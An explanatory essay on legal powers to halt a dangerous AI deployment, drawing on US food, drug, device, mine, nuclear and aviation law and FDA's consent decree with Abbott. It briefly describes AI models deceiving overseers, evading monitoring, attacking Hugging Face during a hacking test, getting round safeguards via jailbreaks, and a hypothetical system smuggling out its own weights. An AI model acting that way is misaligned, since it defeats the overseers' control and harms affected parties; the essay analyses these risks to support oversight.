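# Legal powers to halt a dangerous AI deployment pending root-cause investigation

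## What a legally ordered halt is and what it has to settle

A halting order is a binding instruction from a government agency or a court to stop or restrict an activity before anyone has fully established the facts. Health inspectors use such orders to close restaurants, and aviation authorities use them to ground whole aircraft types. The law in these fields usually also sets out how the activity may resume. Artificial intelligence has become a candidate for such orders because advanced systems sometimes do things that nobody asked them to do, and neither the developer nor the government can always tell immediately how serious the fault is. A company may also stop a system voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2026. Unlike a company under an order, it can then restart the system whenever it chooses.

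### The legal instruments

Governments can halt an activity in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides and how long the halt lasts. An agency emergency order is the fastest, because officials issue it themselves and the company must comply before contesting it. A licence suspension temporarily withdraws permission without cancelling the licence, so it works only where the activity requires one. Lawyers call it a summary suspension if it takes effect immediately and the hearing comes afterwards. A recall requires the seller to take back or repair products it has already supplied.

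Other instruments need a court. To get an injunction, the agency has to persuade a judge, who then orders the company to stop or face contempt. A consent decree is also a court order enforceable through contempt proceedings, but the government and the company agree on its terms. Dissolution goes furthest, because a court or the state ends the corporation's legal existence. It is hardly a halt, since no company remains to fix the fault and restart.

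### Five questions and a closed restaurant

Whichever instrument a government picks, its rules must specify what triggers the halt, how much proof it needs, how much it covers, what the halted party must do in the meantime, and what ends it. Restaurant closures illustrate all five. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the *Food Code 2022*, a model code for restaurants and food shops that has no legal force until a state adopts it. Washington State, for example, has made the code's clause on resuming operations binding in the *Imminent health hazard* section of its Administrative Code.

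If a dozen people fall ill after eating at the same restaurant, the FDA's code requires the owner to close immediately and notify the regulator, because it lists an apparent outbreak of foodborne illness as an emergency, along with floods and sewage backups. The regulator can also suspend the permit on its own, by written notice and without a prior hearing, if it determines from an inspection, or from examining staff, food or records, that an imminent health hazard exists. The owner must stop when a hazard "may exist", while the regulator must find that one does, but neither has to identify the dish or germ responsible first.

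During the closure, the owner may keep open any part of the building that the hazard does not affect. The regulator can put suspect food under a hold order, which keeps it on the premises, unsold, while inspectors sample and test it. Meanwhile, the owner works to correct the conditions listed in the suspension notice. The owner can also ask for a hearing, which the regulator must provide within five business days, but asking for one does not lift the closure. The closed areas can reopen after the owner states in writing that the conditions no longer exist and an inspector confirms this on a visit within the next two business days.

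That last test is about conditions, so if the kitchen is clean and the refrigerators are cold, the restaurant can reopen even if nobody ever learns how the germ got in. This is tolerable because an inspector can see, or measure with a thermometer, most of what makes a kitchen dangerous. It is much less clear that anyone can inspect an AI system and confirm that the dangerous condition is gone.

### What an order could stop in an AI system

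An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the developer produces by training and then runs on servers to answer requests. A government could forbid further training, restrict public access while leaving the company's internal work alone, or bar the developer's own staff from using the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work, so an order against all internal use might also shut down some of the monitoring of the model.

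*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists restrictions a developer can place on a model already in service, drawing on cybersecurity incident response. The developer can block particular users, limit access to an approved list, or cap the number of requests per hour. It can filter outputs, try to remove a single capability such as designing pathogens, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. It can also prohibit high-stakes uses. The most severe measures are taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the servers, and destroying the model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar range of escalating measures, including moving operations that depend on the model to an earlier version.

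An order that restricts only some users can halt a deployment for everyone if the developer cannot identify those users. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time and had to take the model offline for everyone, as Maldonado recounts in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

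### Hosted models and published weights

All of these measures assume that the developer controls the weights. It does with a hosted model, which users reach through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can patch, restrict or switch off the model for all of them at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers.

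Nobody can recall those copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain how little can be done after release. Platforms that host such files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove them, which is a real barrier to casual users. But anyone who saved the file or uploaded it elsewhere still has a working model. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make people install it, and a malicious user can train the safeguards out of the old one. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), current governance frameworks are not equipped for the resulting risks.

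US export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, generally do not cover software already published without restrictions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. A halt on an open-weight model therefore needs to come before publication to be useful. A hosted model would be in much the same position if someone stole its weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

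### Misaligned behaviour, misuse and bypassed safeguards

Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that its developer or operator did not intend, such as deceiving its overseers or acting outside its authority. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the system as a tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes the two because they require defences that have little in common.

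The remedy depends on the cause. If a hacker uses a model to help attack a power station, the developer can close the hacker's account and watch for others like it. If the hacker used a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards, closing the account achieves little because other people can copy the prompt, so the developer has to repair the safeguard. The Fable 5 order followed a report of a jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability (Semafor, *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*). Neither remedy would have helped much in that case, because the fault lay in what the models did with the access they had. For such cases, Shah and colleagues propose better supervision during training and, in case training fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider whose access the company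 limits and whose actions it monitors.

What counts as "misaligned" is open to dispute. Shah and colleagues reserve the word for harm that the system causes knowingly, in a very broad sense of knowing, and they classify honest mistakes separately. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The incidents covered by the Kill Switch Act include harmful conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", whatever the model knew. This wider wording seems better for a halting rule, because a regulator in a hurry cannot prove what a model knew. The drawback is that ordinary engineering failures then come under the same power as deception, although the usual remedies of testing and gradual roll-out may be enough for those failures.

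Real cases will also mix the categories. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. A repair can also move the danger from one category to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but their concern applies to any restart, because an examiner who tests only for the fault that caused the halt could miss one that the repair introduced.

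The distinction between misuse and misaligned behaviour also matters for one objection to halting orders. Maldonado argues that before the government restricts an American hosted model, someone should show that the capability in question is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. Otherwise, the restriction does not improve security and sends users to models that no US authority can switch off. This argument is reasonable for misuse, since a determined hacker can use another model, and Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It is much weaker against a halt for misaligned behaviour. If a model deceives its overseers, stopping it removes that danger even if an equally capable model exists elsewhere.

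### Root causes

A root-cause investigation seeks to establish why a failure happened, while an incident report records what happened. US regulators have long stressed this difference to chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency define a root cause as a "fundamental, underlying, system-related reason" for an incident that points to a correctable failure. The definition comes from OSHA's 2016 fact sheet *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, which gives the example of a worker who slips on a puddle of oil. Investigators who stop at the oil on the floor will have it mopped up and tell the worker to be careful. If they also ask where the oil came from and why it was still there, they may find that the plant has no working programme for inspecting and repairing its equipment.

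The fact sheet also gives the example of a plant that has several leaks of flammable hydrocarbons. None ignites, and the company blames operator error each time. Then another leak ignites and kills several workers. The underlying cause is a funding cut that left the instruments faulty, so the operators could not have prevented the leaks.

Blocking the one prompt that set off a bad response leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a different prompt may bring the response out again. But it is not obvious that a restart should wait for a full explanation of the cause. Restaurant inspectors do not require one before letting a restaurant reopen, and O'Brien and colleagues place root-cause analysis in the recovery stage of an incident, alongside restoring service. Requiring a full explanation could keep a useful system off until the research is finished.

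### The two errors

Any halting rule risks stopping a safe system or leaving a dangerous one running. For a given quality of evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

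The amount of proof a government should need before ordering a halt depends on how wide the order reaches and how long it lasts. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do if it were dangerous and kept running, and *C* the loss from halting it if it were safe. Halting has the lower expected loss when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *C*, a halt is justified when the chance of danger is above 10 percent. If a narrower order would prevent the same harm with a tenth of the loss, the threshold falls to about 1 percent.

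Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence for an advanced AI system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. A mistaken halt can also do considerable harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown can break the applications that other firms have built on a model, which may lead to deaths in certain industries.

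Food law limits the harm from mistaken closures in two ways. The FDA's code keeps them short through quick reinspections and hearings. England also makes authorities pay for some of their errors. Under *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*, an officer who sees an imminent risk to health can close a food business immediately by serving a notice, which lapses unless the officer applies to a magistrates' court within three days. The authority must compensate the business for its losses unless the officer met that deadline and the court is satisfied that the risk existed when the notice was served. This presumably leads authorities to make fewer mistaken closures, but also to leave some dangerous businesses open longer.

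## How much proof the law requires before stopping an activity

Compared with English food law, American law relies less on compensation and more on setting how much proof an official needs before acting and giving the halted party an early chance to contest the order. Congress wrote most of these rules for one industry at a time, so a mine inspector and a drug reviewer apply quite different standards.

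### Standards of evidence

Lawyers rank standards of evidence by how much proof they require. Reasonable suspicion, which police need before they stop someone in the street, is one of the lowest. It requires specific facts that the officer can state, rather than a hunch. Substantial evidence is enough relevant material for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it. A preponderance of the evidence, the normal standard in civil trials, makes the conclusion more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence, which courts require before they end a parent's rights over a child, makes the conclusion highly probable.

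"Reasonable probability", a common phrase in food and device law, describes how likely the harm is, whereas suspicion and substantial evidence describe how sure a decision-maker must be of a fact. This makes it hard to rank alongside them. An official might be certain that one drug kills one user in a thousand, and merely suspect that another kills half of its users. FDA's recall rules for medical devices define a reasonable probability as more likely than not, which is a fairly demanding test. The food statute uses the phrase without defining it.

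An AI regulator would often be unsure both what a model did and how likely it is to cause harm. It might have logs proving that a model deceived its overseers and still have little idea how likely that behaviour is to injure anyone. If a halting law requires "reasonable probability" without saying of what, officials and judges will have to guess whether it means the probability that the model behaved as alleged or the probability that the behaviour will injure someone.

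### What triggers a halt

FDA's power to halt drug trials requires the least proof of the main US powers. A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays or suspends tests of an experimental drug on people. FDA can issue one if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has supplied too little information to assess the risk. CDER, FDA's drug centre, says in *Clinical Hold Decision* that it uses the hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk. FDA can hold missing evidence against a company because companies must file an application before testing a new drug on people. An AI regulator could do the same only if developers had to submit safety evidence before deployment.

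A researcher's misconduct can also support a hold. FDA's *Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* covers cases with "credible evidence" that a researcher seriously broke the trial rules or submitted false information. Ending a trial permanently is harder because the Code of Federal Regulations normally requires FDA to propose termination first and let the company respond.

FDA can detain a batch of food already in the supply chain, keeping it where it is for up to 30 days. FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004) required "credible evidence or information" of a serious threat. In 2011 Congress lowered this to a "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded. To stop a whole food factory from selling anything, FDA must meet a higher standard under the U.S. Code by determining that the factory's food has a reasonable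 probability of causing serious harm or death.

The same phrase triggers a device order, but Congress split that power into two steps. Once FDA makes the finding, the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* section requires it to order the manufacturer to stop distribution immediately and tell hospitals to stop using the device. FDA can order a recall only after offering a hearing. Even then, it cannot recall devices from individual patients, and it must leave them in hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous. An AI law could follow the same sequence by blocking new customers immediately and holding a hearing before cutting off hospitals or utilities that already depend on the model.

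Several other powers require the danger to be imminent, but the meaning of "imminent" varies by industry. FDA's definition of an imminent hazard, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, covers any point in a chain of events that may end in harm, even before the injury occurs. Mine law is stricter. In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), a federal review commission cancelled an order over poor visibility because the government had not proved an impending threat, and a serious hazard that might hurt someone at some future time was not enough.

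The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers pharmacies and distributors that handle controlled drugs, also has a strict test. It can suspend a registration immediately if it shows "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. Congress added that definition in 2016, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) described it as an even higher threshold than before. If testers found that a deployed AI model was concealing its actions from its overseers but had not yet harmed anyone, FDA's definition would probably allow a halt, but the mine and DEA tests probably would not.

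The U.S. Code also covers mine conditions that are not yet an imminent danger. An inspector issues a notice if existing technology cannot fix the conditions and nobody can give reasonable assurance that further mining will stay safe. The Secretary of Labor then investigates, offers a public hearing, and can order people out until the conditions end. This is a useful precedent for a model whose misaligned behaviour nobody knows how to remove, because the lack of a fix is one of the grounds for stopping work.

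Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* section, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order when he or she "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" that requires immediate action. The order must include findings of fact, but the section sets no standard of proof.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs "adequate evidence" to put an order into effect immediately. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes an NRC hearing board that explained the phrase as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence". The NRC can therefore suspend a reactor's licence on evidence that would not win an ordinary civil trial.

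Title 5, section 558(c) of the U.S. Code sets a general rule for federal licences. An agency must normally give the licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the violation is wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Hearing first? | How long it lasts | Review |
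|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold (21 CFR 312.42) | "Unreasonable and significant risk", or too little information to assess risk | FDA's reviewing division | No, but FDA usually discusses the problem first | Until FDA accepts the company's response | FDA replies to a complete response within 30 days |
| Food facility suspension (s. 415(b)) | "Reasonable probability" of serious harm or death | FDA Commissioner personally | No | Until FDA finds no adequate grounds to continue | Informal hearing within 2 business days |
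| Device stop order and recall (s. 518(e)) | "Reasonable probability" of serious harm or death | FDA | No for the stop order, yes for the recall | Until FDA withdraws it | Informal hearing within 10 days |
| Drug suspension (s. 505(e)) | "Imminent hazard to the public health" | Health secretary personally | No | Normally until the withdrawal case ends | Expedited hearing, then the courts |
| FAA emergency order (49 USC 46105(c)) | Administrator's "opinion that an emergency exists" | FAA Administrator | No | Under its own terms or until replaced | For most certificates, an outside board reviews the emergency finding |
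| Mine closure (Mine Act s. 107(a)) | "Imminent danger" | Inspector on site | No | Until an inspector finds the danger and its causes gone | Independent commission, with no temporary relief |
| Immediate NRC order (10 CFR 2.202) | "Adequate evidence" of wilfulness or a need for immediate action | NRC | No | Until a further order | Ruling generally within 15 days, with no stay |
| DEA immediate suspension (21 USC 824(d)) | "Substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" | DEA Administrator | No | Until the case and any court review end | A federal court can dissolve it |
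| General licence rule (5 USC 558(c)) | Wilfulness, or "public health, interest, or safety" | Licensing agency | Exceptions remove prior notice and the chance to comply | Depends on the agency's own statute | Depends on the agency's own statute |

Few of these powers make the agency state in advance what would end the halt. Federal rail law is an exception, because the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* section requires an emergency order to set "standards and procedures for obtaining relief". The mine rule goes further than the restaurant rule on causes, because the inspector must find that the practices behind the danger have also ended. That condition is practical for a blocked ventilation shaft but would be severe for an AI model whose behaviour nobody could explain.

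### Acting before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered putrid, and the warehouse refused to hand them over. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and the officials would then have to prove that the food was bad.

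*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, set the modern test. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. The Court let the government stop the benefits before a full hearing.

The suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug, illustrates this weighing. Reports had linked the drug to lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In July 1977 the health secretary suspended phenformin as an imminent hazard, and seven physicians and six patients asked a federal court to block the order. Judge Corcoran's opinion in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) contains what is needed to apply *Mathews*, though it does not cite that case.

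Patients had a considerable private interest in phenformin, which let them control their blood sugar with fewer dietary restrictions and delay insulin. Corcoran wrote that losing the drug caused the court its "greatest concern". The secretary had reduced that loss by allowing 90 days for the change and planning limited distribution to the few patients who needed the drug.

The risk of error was probably lower than the wide range of death estimates suggests. FDA's drug bureau put deaths at between 0.125 and 2 a year per 1,000 users, but even the low figure was five times the rate for other widely used drugs known to cause deaths. FDA's advisers had unanimously recommended withdrawal, and four of the plaintiffs had testified at a public hearing in May. A longer hearing might have narrowed the range, but it probably would not have changed the decision.

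In the government's favor, the ordinary withdrawal process could take another six to twelve months, and the bureau expected between four and 60 deaths each month. Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. He held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the ordinary proceedings was enough to show an imminent hazard, rejecting the plaintiffs' argument that the term means a crisis. He also held that a suspension is not arbitrary just because respectable scientists disagree. That would help an AI regulator, since experts often disagree about what a model's test results mean. The ruling has limits as a precedent, though, because it came from a single trial judge who deferred heavily to the secretary and left the disputed facts for later.

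Three Supreme Court cases address what must happen after a halt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted the immediate suspension because the test gave probable cause. But it ruled for the trainer because state law did not guarantee him a hearing before he had served the full suspension.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned inspectors' orders to stop surface mining. A lower court had thought mine owners needed a ruling on temporary relief within 24 hours, but the Supreme Court accepted the statute's five days. It also stressed that the statute gave inspectors specific criteria for issuing these orders. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a banking regulator suspended a bank president whom a grand jury had charged with a crime, and he might have waited 90 days for a decision on his suspension.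 The Court allowed the delay, partly because the grand jury was independent of the regulator and had already found probable cause.

*Mallen* suggests that an agency can defend a longer wait for the full hearing if an outside evaluator reproduces the dangerous behaviour before an AI halting order takes effect, because this lowers the risk of error. A regulator acting on one internal report should expect to have to justify the order within days.

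### Asking a court to order the halt

An agency without its own emergency power needs a court injunction to stop an activity. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) set the current test for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. The party asking must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

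The legal route therefore determines who has to persuade the judge. In the phenformin case, the government had already acted, so the physicians and patients had to satisfy an older version of this test to get the drug back. If the secretary had needed an injunction, he would have had to persuade the judge, and the sixteenfold range in the estimated deaths would have been a bigger problem for him.

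A different test applies when an agency has proved a violation and wants to prevent another. Under *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), the judge must find a "cognizable danger of recurrent violation", which means more than a mere possibility. The judge considers how sincerely the defendant intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped, and the nature of its past violations. Courts use this test in FDA cases such as *United States v. Laerdal Manufacturing* (1995), in which a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a device maker that had failed to report problems to FDA. A judge can issue an injunction even if the company has voluntarily stopped, so an AI developer could face one after switching off a model and promising to be careful. But the agency must first prove that someone broke a law, and a model can behave dangerously without its developer having done so.

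Lawyers disagree about how far *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) changes this. The National Labor Relations Board had asked a court to make Starbucks reinstate seven dismissed workers at a Memphis café while the board's case against the company continued. The lower courts granted the order under a lenient test, which depended partly on whether the board had "reasonable cause" to think Starbucks had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that the board must meet all four *Winter* factors, because Congress had not clearly provided otherwise.

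Companies can argue that every agency must now prove irreparable harm. That would include FDA, which could often rely in the past on the idea that Congress had already judged violations of the food and drug law to be harmful. The agencies' best reply is that *Starbucks* concerned a temporary order before anyone had proved a violation, whereas *W.T. Grant* deals with violations already proved. That reply seems sound for permanent injunctions, although the Court has applied a similar four-factor test to those in patent cases. It is weak for preliminary injunctions. The food and drug statute allows injunctions "for cause shown", which is no clearer an exception than the "just and proper" wording that the labour board relied on without success.

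A legislature that wants a test that is easier to meet for dangerous AI systems should therefore write it into the statute. The Mine Act is a partial model. It lets the Secretary of Labor sue over a pattern of violations that, in the Secretary's judgment, is a continuing hazard to miners, and the court must then require whatever steps it considers necessary to protect them.

### Whether lower proof means a shorter halt

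It would be sensible for the law to let weak evidence support only a short halt with a fast hearing, and some of the statutes fit that pattern. A food detention requires only a reason to believe and expires within 30 days. The device law allows a stop order before the hearing but a recall only after it. The FAA chief's opinion is enough to ground an operator, but the National Transportation Safety Board's *How to file Emergency Appeals* sets out a quick timetable for appeals to the board. The operator has two days to challenge the emergency finding, the board rules within five days, and the hearing on the order itself must finish within 30. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* recounts that Congress added this outside check in 2000, after pilots' and airline groups complained that certificate holders had no due process.

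The pattern is much weaker for duration than for hearings. Of the agency orders described here, only food detention has a fixed end date in its statute. Clinical holds are the clearest exception to the pattern, since they need the least proof and can last indefinitely while the company gathers data. The nuclear rules also require only modest proof for a strict halt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* section, nobody hearing the challenge can suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the challenger wins at that stage, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide.

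The DEA needs strong proof to impose a suspension, but the suspension can still be long. In *Gulf Med Pharmacy, Inc. v. Dhillon et al* (2020), a Florida pharmacy asked a court to lift its suspension on 14 April 2020. The court refused ten weeks later, on 23 June, while the DEA's own proceedings were still under way.

The size of the possible harm and the need for prior permission explain these differences better than duration does. Acting on weaker evidence is justified for nuclear plants because they can do enormous damage, and for human drug trials because the company has not yet shown that its product is safe. The breadth of the order also affects who may sign it. A mine inspector acting alone can clear the affected area, but only the FDA Commissioner can suspend a food factory's registration. An AI law could sensibly let a technical official restrict one function of a model but allow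 only an agency head to take the whole model offline.

A statute's wording gives little idea of how readily officials use it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ban a pesticide immediately in an emergency, and it used that power in 1986 against dinoseb, a weedkiller suspected of causing birth defects. Growers challenged the order, and an appeals court sided with them, partly because the agency had not adequately considered their losses. The agency did not issue another such order until 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. In 1962, Congress gave the health secretary the power to suspend drugs as imminent hazards, but no secretary used it until 1977, to suspend the drug phenformin.

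## FDA consent decrees that shut factories

FDA can often stop a factory without using its emergency powers by getting the company to agree to a court order, called a consent decree. These decrees usually cover the restart in much more detail than the halting statutes do. They specify who checks the repairs, who gives permission to resume, and what happens if the problem returns. An AI halting order would need rules on the same points.

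### From inspection to court order

When FDA inspectors find problems at a factory, they list them on a Form 483 and hand it to the company at the end of the visit. At that stage, FDA has not decided whether the company broke the law. The company usually replies within 15 working days. If the reply is inadequate, FDA can send a warning letter that lists the violations and asks how the company will correct them. Neither document forces the company to stop production.

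FDA seeks a binding order by asking the Department of Justice to sue for an injunction under 21 U.S.C. § 332. The company could make the government prove to a judge that an injunction is justified, but it usually consents. In published answers about its own decree, Philips (2024) described such agreements as an alternative to litigation, typically with defined milestones and outside audits.

A company that consents avoids a trial and sometimes an admission. Philips, for example, signed without admitting the government's allegations. A trial would be risky for the company because the government does not have to prove that anyone fell ill. Food is legally adulterated if a company made or stored it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it. The government relied on that rule against Gold Star Distribution, a Minnesota warehouse operator with severe rodent and pest infestations.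 The court's order of 21 September 2026 stops the company from distributing food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics until it complies with the law, according to FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Gold Star Distribution, Inc* (2026).

A company whose factory is already idle also wants a clear route to reopening, and Abbott (2022) presented its decree to investors and the public as such a route. In exchange, the company accepts much closer control than the statute alone would allow. Under Abbott's decree, FDA's decisions stand unless a judge finds them arbitrary or capricious. The judge may consider only FDA's written record, and Abbott cannot demand further documents or question witnesses.

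### Contamination at Abbott's Sturgis factory

Abbott Laboratories makes powdered infant formula at a factory in Sturgis, Michigan. ABC News' *Abbott agrees to settlement over closure of largest baby formula plant* (2026) calls it the largest such factory in the United States. In September 2021, FDA received the first report of an infant who had consumed Abbott formula and fallen ill with *Cronobacter sakazakii*, a bacterium that survives in dry powder and can kill newborns. FDA inspectors visited the factory that month, as they had in September 2019, and production continued.

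A whistleblower made a disclosure about the factory on 19 October 2021. FDA began its next inspection fifteen weeks later, on 31 January 2022, according to the documents collected in Food Safety News' *Mr. Abbott, you are going to face criminal sanctions* (2022). Seventeen days later, on 17 February, FDA warned consumers not to use certain formula from Sturgis, and Abbott voluntarily stopped production and began a recall.

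The government therefore never ordered the original halt. When it filed its complaint and proposed decree on 16 May, the factory had been idle for three months and parents across the country were struggling to find formula. In practice, the decree mainly controlled the restart. *Justice Department Files Complaint And Proposed Consent Decree* (2022) described it as allowing Abbott to resume production while requiring the company to make the factory safer.

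Investigators had not established that the factory caused the illnesses. Four infants had fallen ill and two had died. Food Safety News' *Infant formula producer says it will reopen manufacturing facility* reported that, according to Abbott officials, the factory contained five strains of *Cronobacter* but none exactly matched the bacteria from the patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had bacteria from only two of the four infants to sequence, and those two samples did not match each other. Abbott told investors the CDC had closed its investigation without finding a link.

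Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents food-poisoning victims, draws the opposite lesson from the five strains. In *Mr. Abbott, You Are Not Going to Jail After All* (2026), he cites a former FDA official who told Congress that the strains showed a facility "out of control".

These accounts are compatible. The sequencing is good evidence against a link between the strains found at the factory and the two infants whose bacteria scientists could compare. It provides no evidence about the other two infants, and swabs taken in early 2022 could have missed a strain that was present months earlier. But even if none of the four infants caught the infection from Abbott's formula, a factory with five strains of a dangerous bacterium was unfit to make food for newborns. The government could legally act on those conditions without settling the dispute over the deaths.

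An AI regulator could face the same problem. If an AI agent had access to a company's payment system when money disappeared, investigators might never prove that the agent took it, but they might find that the agent had evaded its monitoring on other occasions. A statute modelled on food law would let the regulator act on the evasion, whereas one that required proof of causation would make the regulator first show that the agent took the money.

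### The terms of the Abbott decree

The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2022) prohibits Abbott from making powdered infant formula at Sturgis until it meets the decree's conditions. The conditions are lighter for specialty products than for everything else, including ordinary formula. Specialty products include formula for infants with metabolic disorders, low birth weight or other unusual medical needs.

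For both groups, Abbott must first hire an independent expert at its own expense and tell FDA who the expert is. Working with the expert, it must check its methods for drying equipment, clean and dry the production areas, and test them for pathogens. The decree allows Abbott to start making specialty products without FDA's written permission once it has sent FDA the expert's report on this work.

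Abbott needs a full remediation plan before it can make ordinary formula. It must write programmes for sanitation, environmental monitoring, product testing and staff training, which the expert reviews and changes where necessary. The expert also examines the factory's records of *Cronobacter* and *Salmonella* back to September 2019 and inspects the whole site. The expert must then certify that Abbott has corrected every deficiency on the latest Form 483 and that the factory's methods are adequate to keep it in compliance.

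FDA then has 20 business days to accept the plans or explain its objections, and it can extend that by another 20. It may reinspect the factory without notice, but the decree does not require it to do so before giving permission. Abbott cannot begin ordinary production until FDA agrees in writing. The decree states several times that FDA's silence does not count as permission, which protects the public if the agency is short of staff but leaves the company waiting.

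Once production resumes, Abbott has to test samples from the beginning, middle and end of each lot of finished product. If a test finds *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella*, Abbott must stop production by the end of the current batch and discard the affected product. It must also send FDA the result within 24 hours, search for the source of the contamination, clean up, and wait for written permission to continue. It has to keep the bacteria for three years and give them to FDA on request. The equivalent for an AI system would be to preserve the exact model version and incident logs so that an outside examiner could repeat the developer's analysis.

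An independent auditor inspects the factory within six months of its full restart, then at least every six months for a year, and annually for three more years. The expert may also serve as the auditor. Abbott normally has ten business days to correct any problems the auditor finds, and the auditor then reports to FDA on whether Abbott corrected them.

The most powerful clause lets FDA stop the factory again by letter if it determines that further corrective action is necessary for compliance. FDA does not need to return to the judge or prove a new violation. Abbott normally has ten business days to respond and can propose alternatives. But if FDA states in the letter that the matter raises a significant public health concern, Abbott must comply immediately and keep complying during any court challenge. The factory stays closed until FDA states in writing that the factory appears to comply.

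Abbott also agrees to pay $30,000 for each day that a violation continues, up to $5 million a year. That maximum is trivial for a company with annual sales of more than $40 billion. Another closure would cost Abbott far more, and contempt proceedings might too. Those proceedings could also be brought against the three Abbott managers named in the decree.

Abbott must wait at least 60 months after resuming ordinary production with FDA's permission before it may ask to be released from the decree. If FDA judges that the company has complied continuously for that time, the government will not oppose the request. The factory therefore runs normally under supervision for most of the decree's duration.

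### Restarting without a proven cause

Abbott began making specialty formula again on 4 June 2022. It stopped within two weeks because a storm flooded parts of the factory, then resumed on 1 July. It restarted production of Similac, its main brand, in late August. Given those dates, Abbott could not ask for release from the decree before August 2027.

None of the restart conditions required Abbott to establish how *Cronobacter* had entered the factory. The expert had to review the contamination records and certify that Abbott had corrected the deficiencies, but Abbott could meet both conditions without knowing which deficiency had let the bacteria in. The decree requires a root-cause analysis only after a new positive test. This is sensible because investigators are much more likely to trace fresh contamination than to reconstruct events from the previous autumn.

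The approach leaves some risk. In a later complaint about Sturgis, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Abbott Agrees to Pay Over $384M to Settle Allegations* (2026), the government alleged that roof leaks were common and that water dripped over equipment. Moisture helps *Cronobacter* grow, so the roof was a plausible contributor. Yet the decree did not require Abbott to submit its plan for assessing whether the roofs and spray dryers needed repair until four months after FDA permitted ordinary production, so the factory could run while Abbott was still assessing one of the more likely causes.

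Testing every lot made this risk easier to accept because it gave Abbott a chance to catch contaminated powder before anyone bought it. The decree also helped by allowing specialty formula first, which gave priority to infants with few alternatives and kept the factory's initial output small while the new procedures were untested.

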